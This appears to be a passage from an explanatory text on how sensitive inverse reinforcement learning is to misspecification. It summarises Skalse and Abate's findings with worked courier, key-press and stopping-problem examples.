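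By either standard, none of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong probabilities of moving between states. Even a small error can do a lot of damage in the courier example. Suppose the courier's true discount factor is 0.89 and the true reward is 10 on delivery, but the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. With that assumption, one reward that fits the courier's walking is −1,790 for reaching the house, 2,000 for leaving it and 200 for each turn spent waiting there. Going to the house and leaving it is then worth 0.9 × 2,000 − 1,790 = 10. With the true discount factor, it is worth 0.89 × 2,000 − 1,790 = −10, so a courier with this reward would never make a delivery.

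Most observers would reject such large payments, and the example works only because nothing limits their size. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions on the reward can remove this kind of failure. If the observer knows that only one step earns a reward, for instance, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. Skalse and Abate also expected that a slightly wrong discount factor would normally make the reward only slightly wrong, but they could not test this with their two standards, under which a reward is either right or wrong.

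Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error. Their measure compares two rewards by removing the effects of shaping and of moving reward between the results of one action, then rescaling what is left. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at most 1. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be misleading, because doubling every reward creates a large distance but changes no preference. It would also be small for two tiny rewards with opposite signs, even though switching from one to the other reverses every preference.

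They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, suppose someone slightly prefers the option on the right and would choose it 51% of the time, but a habit of pressing the left key moves 2% of all choices to the left. The observer sees the right option chosen 49% of the time and infers the opposite preference. The error in behaviour is small, but the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1.

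An observer can misjudge the planner's options as well as the planner. For example, an observer who does not know that a road is closed may conclude that the courier prefers the longer route. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

These results describe the worst case when the observer allows a wide range of rewards. In the stopping problem, the known payoffs leave much less room for error. If the slow chooser has overrated the evidence but the observer assumes the chooser's beliefs are accurate, the observer infers a cost per second of 0.276 instead of 0.307, about 10% too low. The error is larger when the observer assumes the wrong form of planner, as would happen with someone who follows the simpler rule in *Performance-gated deliberation*.
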